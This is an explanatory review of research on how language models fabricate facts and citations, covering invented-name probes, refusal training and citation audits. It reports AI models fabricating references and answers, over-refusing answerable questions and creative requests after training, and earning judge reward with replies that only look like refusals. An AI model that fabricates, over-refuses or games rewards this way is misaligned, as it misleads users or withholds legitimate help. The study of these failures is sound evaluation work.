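When asked which country Tedoso Hall, an invented landmark, is in, a model answered "United States". Lu and colleagues chart the fabrication rate for each relation but don't list the figures, so the size of the effect can only be estimated from their fitted line. Across the four models, an extra 0.1 of linearity goes with about 15 percentage points more fabrication. A landmark's country scores 0.32 higher on linearity than a company's CEO, which implies about 48 points more fabrication when the names are invented.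 An evaluator would conclude that landmarks are the riskier subject.

The results for real facts suggest the opposite. Hernandez and colleagues counted how many of these facts GPT-J, an older open model, completed correctly after seeing eight examples. It gave the correct country for 565 of 836 landmarks (68%), but the correct CEO for only 90 of 298 companies (30%). The table also includes the other three relations for which Lu and colleagues give a linearity score in their examples.

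| Question | Linearity | Real facts | GPT-J correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the company's CEO? | 0.62 | 298 | 90 | 30% |
| Who is the person's father? | 0.69 | 991 | 206 | 21% |
| Which company developed the product? | 0.92 | 522 | 366 | 70% |
| Which constellation is the star in? | 0.92 | 362 | 276 | 76% |
| Which country is the landmark in? | 0.94 | 836 | 565 | 68% |

GPT-J is not one of the four models in SyntHal, and five relations are too few for a correlation. But the gap between the two less linear relations and the three more linear ones is large.

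The full reversal, from worst on invented subjects to best on real ones, is still an inference. Lu and colleagues correlate linearity with fabrication on invented subjects and, separately, with accuracy on real ones. They don't correlate the two outcomes with each other. If the first two correlations were 0.6 and 0.5 over the same relations, the third could be anywhere in the range

0.6 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.30 ± 0.69

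or from about −0.4 to 1. A positive value is more likely, but a negative one is possible. Their released data include the counts for each relation, so this would be easy to check.

### Accurate answers can still mean more fabrication

Like the error rate on PreciseWikiQA, accuracy among answered questions leaves out refusals, so a model can fabricate more often on a subject where its answers are more accurate. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions about real landmarks and gets 30% of those answers wrong. It fabricates on 28.5% of the landmark questions. If it answers only 30% of questions about CEOs and gets 70% of those answers wrong, it fabricates on 21% of the CEO questions.

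Refusals hardly matter for a model like GPT-J, which completes text and has no training in declining, so the landmark questions produce more accurate answers and less fabrication. For a chatbot, whether they produce less fabrication depends on how often it declines each kind of question about real subjects. The probe may help predict those refusals, since it shows which questions a model answers without the relevant knowledge, but it can't show how often the model has that knowledge.

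Lu and colleagues also examined the four models' 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects across the 15 relations. They counted 81% as plausible, and the plausible share correlates with linearity at 0.75 to 0.82. "Plausible" has a narrow meaning here, so the correlation may not mean that errors in the more linear relations are harder to notice. France is a plausible country for any landmark because it exists. "Salomon Menuhin", which a model gave as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, is not plausible because no publicly known person has that name, though most users would find the invented father just as believable. Some of the correlation probably arises because a model asked for a country will almost always name one that exists, whereas a model asked for a father can easily make up a name.

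### Why would the same relations do well on real subjects?

One possible reason is that the training data cover them better. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that linear representations are strongly connected to how often a subject and its answer appear together in the training data, and that linearity is highly correlated with accuracy on the relation. A model that has seen many landmarks mentioned with their countries may learn both the individual facts and a general rule. The facts would help it answer questions about real landmarks, but the rule could also lead it to name a country for an invented one such as Tedoso Hall.

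*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) found that a method that never uses the relation can largely predict which relations are linear. It favours the explanation that models recall answers more readily for some subjects than for others. That would account for high accuracy on real subjects, but it is less clear why a model would give an answer for an invented landmark, since it has learned no country for it.

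Lu and colleagues do not claim to have shown a causal mechanism. They fitted their maps on real subjects and never checked whether the map for landmarks, applied to Tedoso Hall, gives the country the model named. Hernandez and colleagues did intervene on real subjects. They ran a map backwards to work out how to change GPT-J's representation of Miles Davis so that the model's answer changed from trumpet to guitar. A similar intervention on invented subjects would test whether these maps cause fabrication.

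How far the reversal extends also depends on how often the subjects appear in training data. Many of the facts that Hernandez and colleagues collected are about famous subjects, such as the Space Needle. For an obscure real landmark, a model may have the general rule but not the fact, as with Tedoso Hall. One model named Nike as the developer of the iISO flash shoe, a real camera fitting. If such cases are common, the relations that look worst on the probe could also be worst for obscure subjects, even though they are among the best for famous ones. Splitting the real facts by subject frequency would show whether the reversal disappears for rare subjects.

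### The instruction changes the rates

Lu and colleagues warn against applying their absolute rates to other prompts, languages, domains or model sizes. Their own rates changed with the prompt. They repeated the SyntHal test without its opening instructions, which told the model it was a helpful assistant and should answer in a short phrase. They then ran it with an instruction to say "I don't know" when the model doesn't know. The rates below are percentages of invented subjects for which the model gave an answer, averaged over the 15 relations.

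| Model | Short phrase | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" | Correlation with linearity, short phrase | Correlation with linearity, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.58 | −0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0 | 26.7 | 3.9 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 7B | 63.5 | 37.8 | 0.0 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1 | 27.2 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

For three models, the pattern across relations persists without the short-phrase instruction. Llama fabricates too rarely without the instruction for its correlation to mean anything. The fabrication rates and the ranking of the models do change. Qwen is 24 points worse than Gemma with the instruction and 11 points better without it.

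In the short-phrase setting, the fabrication rate for invented subjects averages 55% across the four models. For real subjects, the 13,960 wrong answers are about 41% of the questions, if every model received all 8,515 facts that Hernandez and colleagues list for these relations. Some of those answers may be right, since a company can change its CEO after a dataset is made. The two figures are fairly close, but removing the two sentences of opening instructions lowers the average for invented subjects to 23%. To estimate a chatbot's fabrication rate, an evaluator would need to use the chatbot's actual instructions for questions about both real and invented subjects.

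## Training experiments: whether learned refusal carries over to real gaps in knowledge

When Lu and colleagues told Qwen2.5 7B to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, it stopped fabricating about SyntHal's invented subjects altogether. Users rarely add such an instruction, so developers try to train the behaviour into the model. If the false acceptance rate falls after training, fabrication on real questions may have fallen too, or the model may only have learned to refuse when it sees cues such as odd-looking names.

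No one appears to have published the most direct experiment, which would train a model to decline questions about invented names and then test it on questions about obscure real names. The closest experiments train models on unanswerable maths problems, on lists of names, or on real facts that the models get wrong.

### Refusal that disappears with the instruction

Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kinds that score well. The training questions included trivia and maths, and a quarter of the maths problems had no answer. A correct short answer scored 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than refusing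 whenever the chance of being right is above 10%.

The researchers tested the models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier trivia set whose training questions the models had been trained on. They also used SelfAware, a set of questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | MiMo, before | MiMo, after | Qwen3, before | Qwen3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
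| SelfAware, refused | 71.1 | 85.9 | 53.9 | 96.5 |
| TriviaQA, correct | 36.5 | 45.9 | 33.7 | 45.4 |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 61.5 | 27.9 | 65.9 | 28.9 |
| SimpleQA, correct | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 51.1 | 14.2 | 70.6 | 13.0 |

The SimpleQA result is good evidence that learned refusal carries over to real gaps in knowledge. These models know almost none of the answers, and after training they mostly decline instead of guessing. On TriviaQA, where they know more, they still answer about three-quarters of the questions. But the training included real trivia questions that the models got wrong, so the result doesn't show how well training on unanswerable maths alone would have worked, and it shows nothing about invented names.

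Wang and colleagues also tested how much the refusals depend on the prompt's wording. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without the instruction in any test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that comes before each conversation.

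Surprisingly, the half of the training without the instruction made no difference. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already sometimes produces. A model that never refuses without the instruction never earns the reward for doing so. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but a later experiment is consistent with it.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 models on a single problem, which asks for the price of a payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. A frozen copy of the model was given the problem and an instruction to abstain if it was unanswerable. The model being trained was given only the problem, and each update moved its word choices closer to the copy's, so it had to learn to abstain without the instruction.

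After ten training updates, Qwen3-4B abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable test questions, up from 47.0%, with no instruction in the prompt. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it wrongly abstained on 3.2% of them, up from none. Adding the instruction to the untrained model's prompt raised abstention only to 74.8%. The 8-billion-parameter model improved about as much as Qwen3-4B, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose only from 53.5% to 64.1%.

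The gains extended from arithmetic to history and graduate-level science, but in every test question the model could find the problem by reading carefully. Before training, Qwen3-4B often wrote in its reasoning that a premise was missing, and more than two times in five it went on to invent one. The training taught it to act on what it had detected. A question about who wrote a little-cited paper is complete, so the model has to assess its own knowledge.

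In the experiment, training on one payphone problem raised abstention by 39 points, so a large improvement on the probe doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned much.

### Better synthetic scores, worse answers

An older experiment shows that a model can improve on a synthetic test while getting worse at real tasks. Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, gave models a list of random names and asked for the first few that start with a given letter. Any name in the reply that isn't on the list is a fabrication, and software can detect it instantly.

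They trained two 13-billion-parameter models, Orca and Vicuna, on this task. They either adjusted all of a model's weights or kept the weights fixed and tuned a string of numbers attached to the system message. They tried each method with the name lists alone and with ordinary questions mixed in. On the ordinary questions, the training penalised any change from the original model's replies. They then tested the models on answering questions from search results, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports. The figures below are average hallucination rates across these three tasks, in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

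| Model | Original | All weights, lists only | All weights, mixed | System message, lists only | System message, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 25.8 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 23.6 | 18.3 |
| Vicuna | 35.9 | 58.2 | 33.7 | 48.3 | 33.4 |

Training reduced fabrication on the name lists, whether it adjusted the weights or the system message. On the realistic tasks, four of the eight trained versions hallucinated less than the original and four hallucinated more, so a developer could not have used the synthetic score alone to decide which version to release.

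These tasks supply all the information needed for a correct reply, so the errors come from misusing a document rather than from gaps in knowledge. The experiment is therefore relevant to the invented-name probe only by analogy. It is still useful because Jones and colleagues tested realistic tasks directly, which most later work on refusal training has not done for factual questions.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, report what looks like much stronger transfer. They first found that reinforcement learning on competition maths makes models refuse less often. One Qwen2.5 7B model refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% after it. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for answering these with "I don't know".

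Adding unanswerable maths problems to the training also made the models refuse far more questions outside maths. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B refused 1% of SelfAware's questions when trained without these problems and 94% when trained with them. Refusals rose from 9% to 99% for the instruction-tuned version and from 1% to 70% for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on answerable maths usually fell by a few points, though by as much as ten on one small test. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge.

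That conclusion goes further than the evidence. All of their answerable test questions are maths problems, so they never measured how often the model refuses factual questions it could answer. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything except solvable maths would also score close to 100% on SelfAware. Every training question also came with an instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate, so the behaviour may depend on that instruction, as it did for Wang and colleagues.

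### What the "I don't know" labels are attached to

The choice of training items matters because a model can learn any pattern that separates the questions it should decline from the rest. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, demonstrated this with Llama 2 7B and TriviaQA. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counting the wrong ones. Then they fine-tuned three versions:

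- The first learned the correct answer to every question. On unfamiliar test questions, it mostly gave wrong answers.
- The second learned correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. The less familiar a test question was, the more often it said "I don't know".
- The third learned the same number of "I don't know" replies, but spread across questions regardless of familiarity. It said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not a test question was familiar.

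The second and third versions saw equally many refusals, but only the second learned when to refuse. Kang and colleagues explain this with what they call an intelligent "blind guess". A model can't work out the right reply to an unfamiliar training question from what it knows, so it learns the single distribution of replies that does best across all of them:

P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ loss(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar training examples i

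where sᵢ is the target reply or reward for example i. At test time, the model falls back on P_unf for anything unfamiliar. In a multiple-choice version, they arranged that the answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, half of each. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions then drifted towards an even split between B and C.

Training a model to decline questions about invented names may also help with obscure real ones. Both are unfamiliar, so the model may learn to decline unfamiliar subjects generally. But if all the invented names in training look odd and all the real ones look ordinary, a model that reacts to spelling would make the same training errors as one that reacts to missing knowledge, so the training would not favour the second.

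Most abstention training avoids this problem by using the model's own failures. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers check which questions a model answers correctly and train it to refuse the others. The labels then differ from model to model even though the questions look the same. The paper also notes that this training can make a model refuse questions it could answer.

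Even labels of this kind may miss some gaps in knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* distinguishes two kinds of wrong answer. Some hardly depend on the subject, as when a model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston guesses that she was born in Portland. Others come from a real association, as when a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The researchers trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had drawn errors of the first kind and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it got right. They tested it on 200 new questions of each type.

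| Before training, the model gave | Refused after training |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer unrelated to the subject | 82% |
| A wrong answer based on an association | 28% |
| A correct answer | 29.5% |

Refusal carried over well to other subjects the model knew little about. On subjects it associated with an answer, the model refused questions it would have answered wrongly no more often than ones it would have answered correctly. This is what one would expect if the training had strengthened a reaction to unfamiliar subjects, like the recognition signal found inside several models. When the model was trained on the association-based errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that would have led to errors of that kind.

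The study also reports how common each type of answer is for little-known and well-known subjects. If the refusal rates above apply equally to both groups, training would cut wrong answers from 95% to about 18% for the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, and from 48% to about 16% for the most-viewed. But for the most-viewed subjects, it would also cut correct answers from 52% to about 37%, and association-based errors would rise from 29% to about 62% of the remaining mistakes. A developer could expect a large benefit on obscure questions and a much worse tradeoff on popular ones. This experiment used only real subjects, and training on invented names would add the risk that the model learns to react to how a name looks.

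### Invented concepts and biographies after the same training

Some researchers have run the experiment in the opposite direction, training on real gaps in knowledge and testing on invented things. The main test they use is UnknownBench, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*. It has three parts, each with answerable questions as a control:

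- 2,078 questions about invented animals, sports, foods, countries, medicines and everyday nouns, and 2,072 similar questions about real ones.
- Questions with false premises about real things.
- Natural questions in which an invented word replaces one noun.

The invented words came from a fantasy name generator, so many probably look invented. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones.

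In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to fine-tune Qwen3-4B on about 3,500 crowd-written conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers containing facts it hasn't learned, which may teach it to make facts up. FLAME avoids this by using the model's own answers as training targets for factual questions. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the model's own answers but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. UNITcut removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability.

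Their most effective method, Recall Rewrite, splits each training answer into separate claims and asks the model five questions about each factual claim, repeating each question once. It keeps a claim only if at least two questions get an answer that confirms it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. If too little of the original answer survives, the method trains the model to refuse, which happened in 302 cases. The method adds no invented concepts to the training data.

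The table compares results on the first part of UnknownBench with results on short biographies of 500 real people, many of them obscure. The false refusal rates are calculated from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues publish.

| Training method | Invented concepts accepted | Real concepts refused | Biographies refused | Biography claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.1% | 11.7% | 4 | 36.0% |
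| FLAME | 56.1% | 12.6% | 6 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 60.9% | 12.1% | 6 | 42.3% |
| UNITcut | 62.3% | 14.3% | 3 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 33.7% | 26.6% | 252 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite improved both results. With Evidence Rewrite and UNITcut, the model still wrote about almost everyone and its biographies became more accurate, but it also accepted more invented concepts. A developer who relied on the probe would therefore have rejected two useful changes. The probe can't detect improvements in the accuracy of what the model writes, because there is nothing accurate to write about an invented concept.

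Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse real concepts more than twice as often, so part of its better probe score comes from a general readiness to refuse. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate this from better judgement. Suppose that every question produces some level of doubt in the model, and that the model refuses when the doubt passes a fixed limit. If the levels for real and invented concepts form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

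d′ = z(refusal rate, invented) − z(refusal rate, real)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that simply becomes readier to refuse has higher rates on both, but the same d′.

For ordinary fine-tuning, d′ is −0.15 − (−1.19) = 1.04, and for Recall Rewrite it is 0.42 − (−0.63) = 1.05. On this measure, Recall Rewrite made the model readier to refuse but no better at telling invented concepts from real ones. On the other two parts of UnknownBench, d′ rose slightly for questions with an invented noun (0.72 to 0.88) and fell for questions with false premises (1.37 to 1.12). The calculation is rough because the curves may not have equal widths and some refusals of real concepts may reflect gaps in what a small model knows.

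The model still became more reliable on real people. From the published counts, false claims in its biographies fell by about 78%, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, while true claims fell by 49%. Becker and colleagues found that the ordinary model had made things up about nearly all the people this model refused to describe. Training a model to refuse more readily can therefore be useful even if its judgement doesn't improve, as long as it refuses reasonably often in the cases where it would otherwise make things up. Besides losing true claims, the model also refused 30 of 541 requests on a test of following instructions. The refused requests were mostly for creative writing.

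A further experiment by the same team is the best evidence that the surrounding answers matter as well as the refusals. They trained three versions with the same 302 refusals and the same number of other answers, changing only whether the factual claims in those answers were ones the model already knew. When all of them were, the trained model declined to describe 214 of the 500 people. When half or none of them were, it declined only 13 or 4, and it refused invented concepts about as rarely as the ordinary model. Learning to state unfamiliar facts had cancelled almost everything that the refusals taught. (The answers with only unknown claims were also somewhat shorter, which the team could not control.)

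A result from *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Models trained to say "I don't know" declined 96.6% of questions about artificial entities, compared with 90.3% for models that only had an instruction in the prompt. Because the prompted models already declined so often, this test could hardly distinguish a good training method from a mediocre one.

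These results don't show that training a model to detect invented names helps it detect real gaps in its knowledge. A model that learns to detect missing knowledge should also decline invented names, because it has no information about them. But a model may learn to detect invented names without ever having to check whether it has the information to answer.

### Controls for cue learning

Most probes include only the kind of item in the first row of the table below, for which both kinds of learning give the same result. The other rows distinguish between them, except the last, which tests whether the model still answers ordinary questions.

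| Test item | Model that learned how names look | Model that learned to notice missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, odd-looking name | Declines | Declines |
| Invented, ordinary-looking name | Answers | Declines |
| Real, odd-looking name, fact known | Declines | Answers |
| Real, ordinary-looking name, fact unknown | Answers | Declines |
| Real, ordinary-looking name, fact known | Answers | Answers |

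*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) comes close to this design but tests steering instead of training. Its test set has 30 obvious fakes, 30 subtle ones with invented dates and numbers, and 55 real items, of which 25 are easy, 20 obscure and 10 tricky-sounding. Steering raised refusals from 40% to 73% on the obvious fakes and from 13% to 60% on the subtle ones. The steered model wrongly refused only one real item, and its accuracy on the tricky-sounding items stayed at 60%. A model that reacted only to odd names would have done worse on those items, though ten is a very small sample. The model could already answer all 20 obscure questions, so the set has no equivalent of the fourth row and tests for false refusals on obscure subjects but not for fabrication.

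To fill the fourth row, an evaluator has to know which facts a particular model lacks. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a simple method that could help. The researchers let a model refuse SimpleQA questions, then asked the refused questions again with a prompt that forces an answer. The refusals were justified if the forced answers are mostly wrong, but if many are right, something other than missing knowledge triggered them.

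Other controls change the training instead of the test. Li and Gu restored the missing rate in the payphone problem and repeated their training on this answerable version. Abstention on unanswerable questions was then 45.8%, about the same as before training, compared with 86.1% after training on the original problem. The gain therefore came from the missing information, not from the training procedure or the subject of payphones. The equivalent for the probe would be to train one model on invented names and another on real names that look the same.

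Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained Qwen2.5 14B to refuse causal claims that the evidence doesn't support. One copy learned from claims paired with their proper judgements, and a placebo copy learned from the same material with the pairings scrambled. The properly trained model correctly refused all 40 flawed claims, up from 25% before training, and wrongly refused 1.1% of 281 sound ones. The placebo model correctly refused 5% of the flawed claims and wrongly refused 91.1% of the sound ones, so it had learned to refuse claims without learning which ones to refuse.

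An automatic judge rated 56.2% of the placebo model's replies to flawed claims as correct, compared with 5% in blind ratings by other models. No human experts rated the replies. A similar judge supplied the reward during training, so a model could in principle earn reward for replies that only look like sound refusals. Yin cites two other 2026 studies that identify such shortcuts as a risk of rewarding refusal.

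In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), training brought refusals of unanswerable questions about images close to 100%, but some of the replies refused and tried to answer anyway. A simple refusal count would hide this failure. The same could happen on the probe if a judge looks only for phrases such as "I have no information". Liu and colleagues' original UnknownBench scoring, for instance, relied on keywords.

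### How much a trained score is still worth

A probe score is most informative when the developer has not trained the model on invented names. If training on the model's own failures also lowers the false acceptance rate, as it did with Recall Rewrite, the drop independently confirms that the model is more likely to decline unfamiliar questions. The false refusal rate then shows how much of the change is extra caution. But the score will miss improvements like those from UNITcut, and it gives little information about subjects the model recognises.

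Once a developer has trained a model on invented names, a low fabrication score on more names from the same generator shows only that the training worked on names of that kind. The improvement may not carry over to real questions. The smaller Apertus model, for example, improved greatly on generated names but not on short real questions, though nobody has established which part of its training caused this result.

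A developer can recover some of the lost information by testing names made in a different way, removing any instruction used in training and adding the controls above. If the improvement remains, it probably extends to obscure real subjects that the model doesn't recognise, but how far is a guess until someone runs the missing experiment. The developer would also need to repeat the tests after any later training, since *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning can weaken abstention.

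It would be simpler to keep invented names out of the training data. A developer who has already trained on them should stop using the invented-name test to predict fabrication and measure it directly on obscure real questions, even though someone then has to check the answers.

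## Citations: sources the model supplies itself

A test with invented names always puts the invented name in the question. When a user asks for references, the model supplies the names itself, so it can make up a paper even if the question contains no invented name.

### Recognising a name and producing one

When someone asks who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", the model reads the unfamiliar title before it replies. In the models whose internals researchers have studied, an unfamiliar name makes refusal more likely. A request for ten papers on the treatment of depression contains nothing unfamiliar, so the model is likely to start answering. If it then makes up a title, it does so one likely word at a time, and the title is complete only when it is already in the reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku made its mistake about Andrej Karpathy on a request of this kind, in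 which the user supplied a familiar name and the model had to supply the paper.

Being careful also takes a different form. A model passes the probe by declining, but the careful response to a request for sources is usually a shorter list. Suppose a user asks for n references, the model remembers k suitable papers well enough to cite them, and it always fills the list. When k is smaller than n,

fabricated share = (n − k) / n

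When asked for 20 references, a model that fills the list fabricates 5% of it if it remembers 19 papers and 30% if it remembers 14. It could have a perfect score on invented names in either case, because that test doesn't measure how many papers a model remembers or whether it stops when it runs out.

A model that is good at spotting invented names could, in principle, check its own references before sending them, and it seems to have some of the information it would need. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) collected 69,557 references from ten commercial models without web search. References that a model gave in only one of three runs of the same prompt matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. Real papers tend to recur across runs more than invented ones do, but a model that writes a single reply doesn't compare runs.

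### HalluHard's cited conversations

The main part of HalluHard, by Fan and colleagues, tests whether models can support what they write. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have 5 to 30 citations and half have more than 1,000. One question asks how survival analysis handles censored observations. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside programming, every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with inline citations.

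To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the questions in each of the three cited subjects and checked up to five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. Their automatic judge searches for the cited source, reads its full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. On a sample of research claims, it agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time about references and 87.9% of the time about content.

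The table gives the results on research questions for two models from late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking. All figures are percentages of claims. The last row is the third row minus the first.

| Fault | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reference | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Source doesn't support the claim | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
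| Either fault | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Correct reference, unsupported claim | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |

Without search, unsupported content is far more common than faulty references, but the first two rows overlap heavily because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. The last row counts only claims that cite a real source correctly but aren't supported by it. These make up almost half of all claims for each model, more than the claims with faulty references.

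In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, with correct details. But it wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", while the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

A probe can catch a model that accepts an invented paper title, but it can't catch the SimpleQA error, in which the model misdescribes a real paper, because someone has to read the paper to notice. Fan and colleagues suspect that models make this error so often because titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details appear mainly in its full text. A model may therefore recognise a paper but know very little of what it says, and recognising a name seems most likely to lead to fabrication in such cases.

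Both verdicts are strict, so the rates in the table include errors other than pure invention. Under the judge's published instructions for legal claims, which resemble those for research, a reference fails if any stated detail is wrong, such as the year, and a claim fails if the source supports it only in part. A real paper cited with the wrong page number counts as a faulty reference, as does a paper that doesn't exist.

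In the longer conversations, models sometimes repeat an incorrect reference after the user has moved on to the next question. A single question about an invented name can't detect this problem. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect references (20%) in later turns, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

### Models cite familiar subjects more accurately

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews, each with at least 20 citations, on three mental disorders. They searched several databases by hand for all 176 references and could not find 35 (20%). The fabricated share was 6% for major depressive disorder (4 of 68 references), 28% for binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48), which is much less studied.

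This fits the idea that a model runs out of papers it remembers and keeps writing. But the evidence comes from only six generated texts, two for each disorder, and references within one text are not independent. Narrowing the review topic also had no consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, fabrication rose from 17% in the general review to 46% in a review of digital treatments. For body dysmorphic disorder, it fell from 32% to 24%.

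Of the 141 references that existed, 64 contained at least one error. Counting those as faulty, as HalluHard's rule does, would raise the failure rate from 20% to 56%. Checking only that links worked would have missed some fabrications, since 21 of the 33 fabricated references with a DOI linked to an unrelated article.

Naser found the same pattern in a larger sample. The software could not verify 26.6% of references in language processing and AI, which online sources cover heavily, and 50.1% in structural engineering. All ten models also did worse when asked for "recent" work than for "seminal" work, by about 19 points overall.

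These numbers depend heavily on the matching rule. Naser's software scores each reference from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year match a database record. Of all the references, 41.7% fail with a cut-off of 80, but only 17.4% fail with a cut-off of 65. A model with web search checked 75 of the references that fall between the two cut-offs and judged 71 of them real. The 17.4% figure is therefore probably closer to the share of references to papers that don't exist, and the 41.7% figure also includes real papers with garbled details.

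Differences between models also shrink under the lenient rule. GPT-5-mini has the lowest failure rate under both rules, at 11.4% under the strict rule and 9.3% under the lenient one. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest rate under the strict rule, at 56.8%, but its rate falls to 22.8% under the lenient one. Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from references that were nearly right.

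GPT-5-mini also shows how a model can be careful without refusing. It gave 3,555 references, while the older GPT-4o-mini gave 7,824 in response to the same prompts. Under the strict rule, GPT-5-mini produced 26% fewer verified references and 89% fewer unverified ones. Evaluators who want to measure caution about sources could report both numbers, which serve the same purpose as the probe's false acceptance and false refusal rates.

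When the prompts asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the ten models produced a formal citation in 3,030 replies. Naser concludes that the prompt induces the fabrication, which is not intrinsic to the models. The result does show that models normally fabricate citations only when asked for references. But models given identical requests differed by a factor of five under the strict rule and by more than two under the lenient one, so fabrication also depends on the model.

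Accurate references don't guarantee accurate claims. GPT-5-mini and Haiku 4.5 are at opposite ends of Naser's ranking, but their claims failed at almost the same rate on HalluHard's research questions without search (92.6% and 92.9%). Most of these failures were unsupported content, which Naser did not measure. A test that only checks whether cited papers exist would therefore measure little of this larger problem, even if it used an open request for references.

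### Invented references in papers

Fabricated references do reach published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. They looked for titles that match nothing in two large indexes or Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search, so they took the failure rate from before language models came into wide use as a baseline and counted only the excess:

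estimated fabrication rate = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before

By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, and 0.21% on bioRxiv, which covers biology. It was 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for social science and law, and 0.27% in a sample of journal articles from PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. In the preprints they traced to journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

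These rates are far below the 20% or more that experiments find when models write the references, because they measure something different:

rate in papers = share of references a model supplied × share of those fabricated × share the authors fail to catch

If models supply 5% of references and fabricate 20% of those, and authors miss 30% of the fabrications, then 0.3% of the references in papers are fabricated. The rate is the same if models supply 1% and fabricate 60% of those, and authors miss half the fabrications. Audits of papers therefore measure how many fabricated references remain in papers, but we can't work out from them how often a model fabricates.

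Fabrication rates look much higher when counted per paper than per reference. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites an investigation that found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of 300 submissions (20%) sampled from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. That may be consistent with a rate of 0.39% of references. If 0.4% of references are fabricated and a paper has 50 references, the chance that at least one is fabricated is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18%, assuming that the errors are independent.

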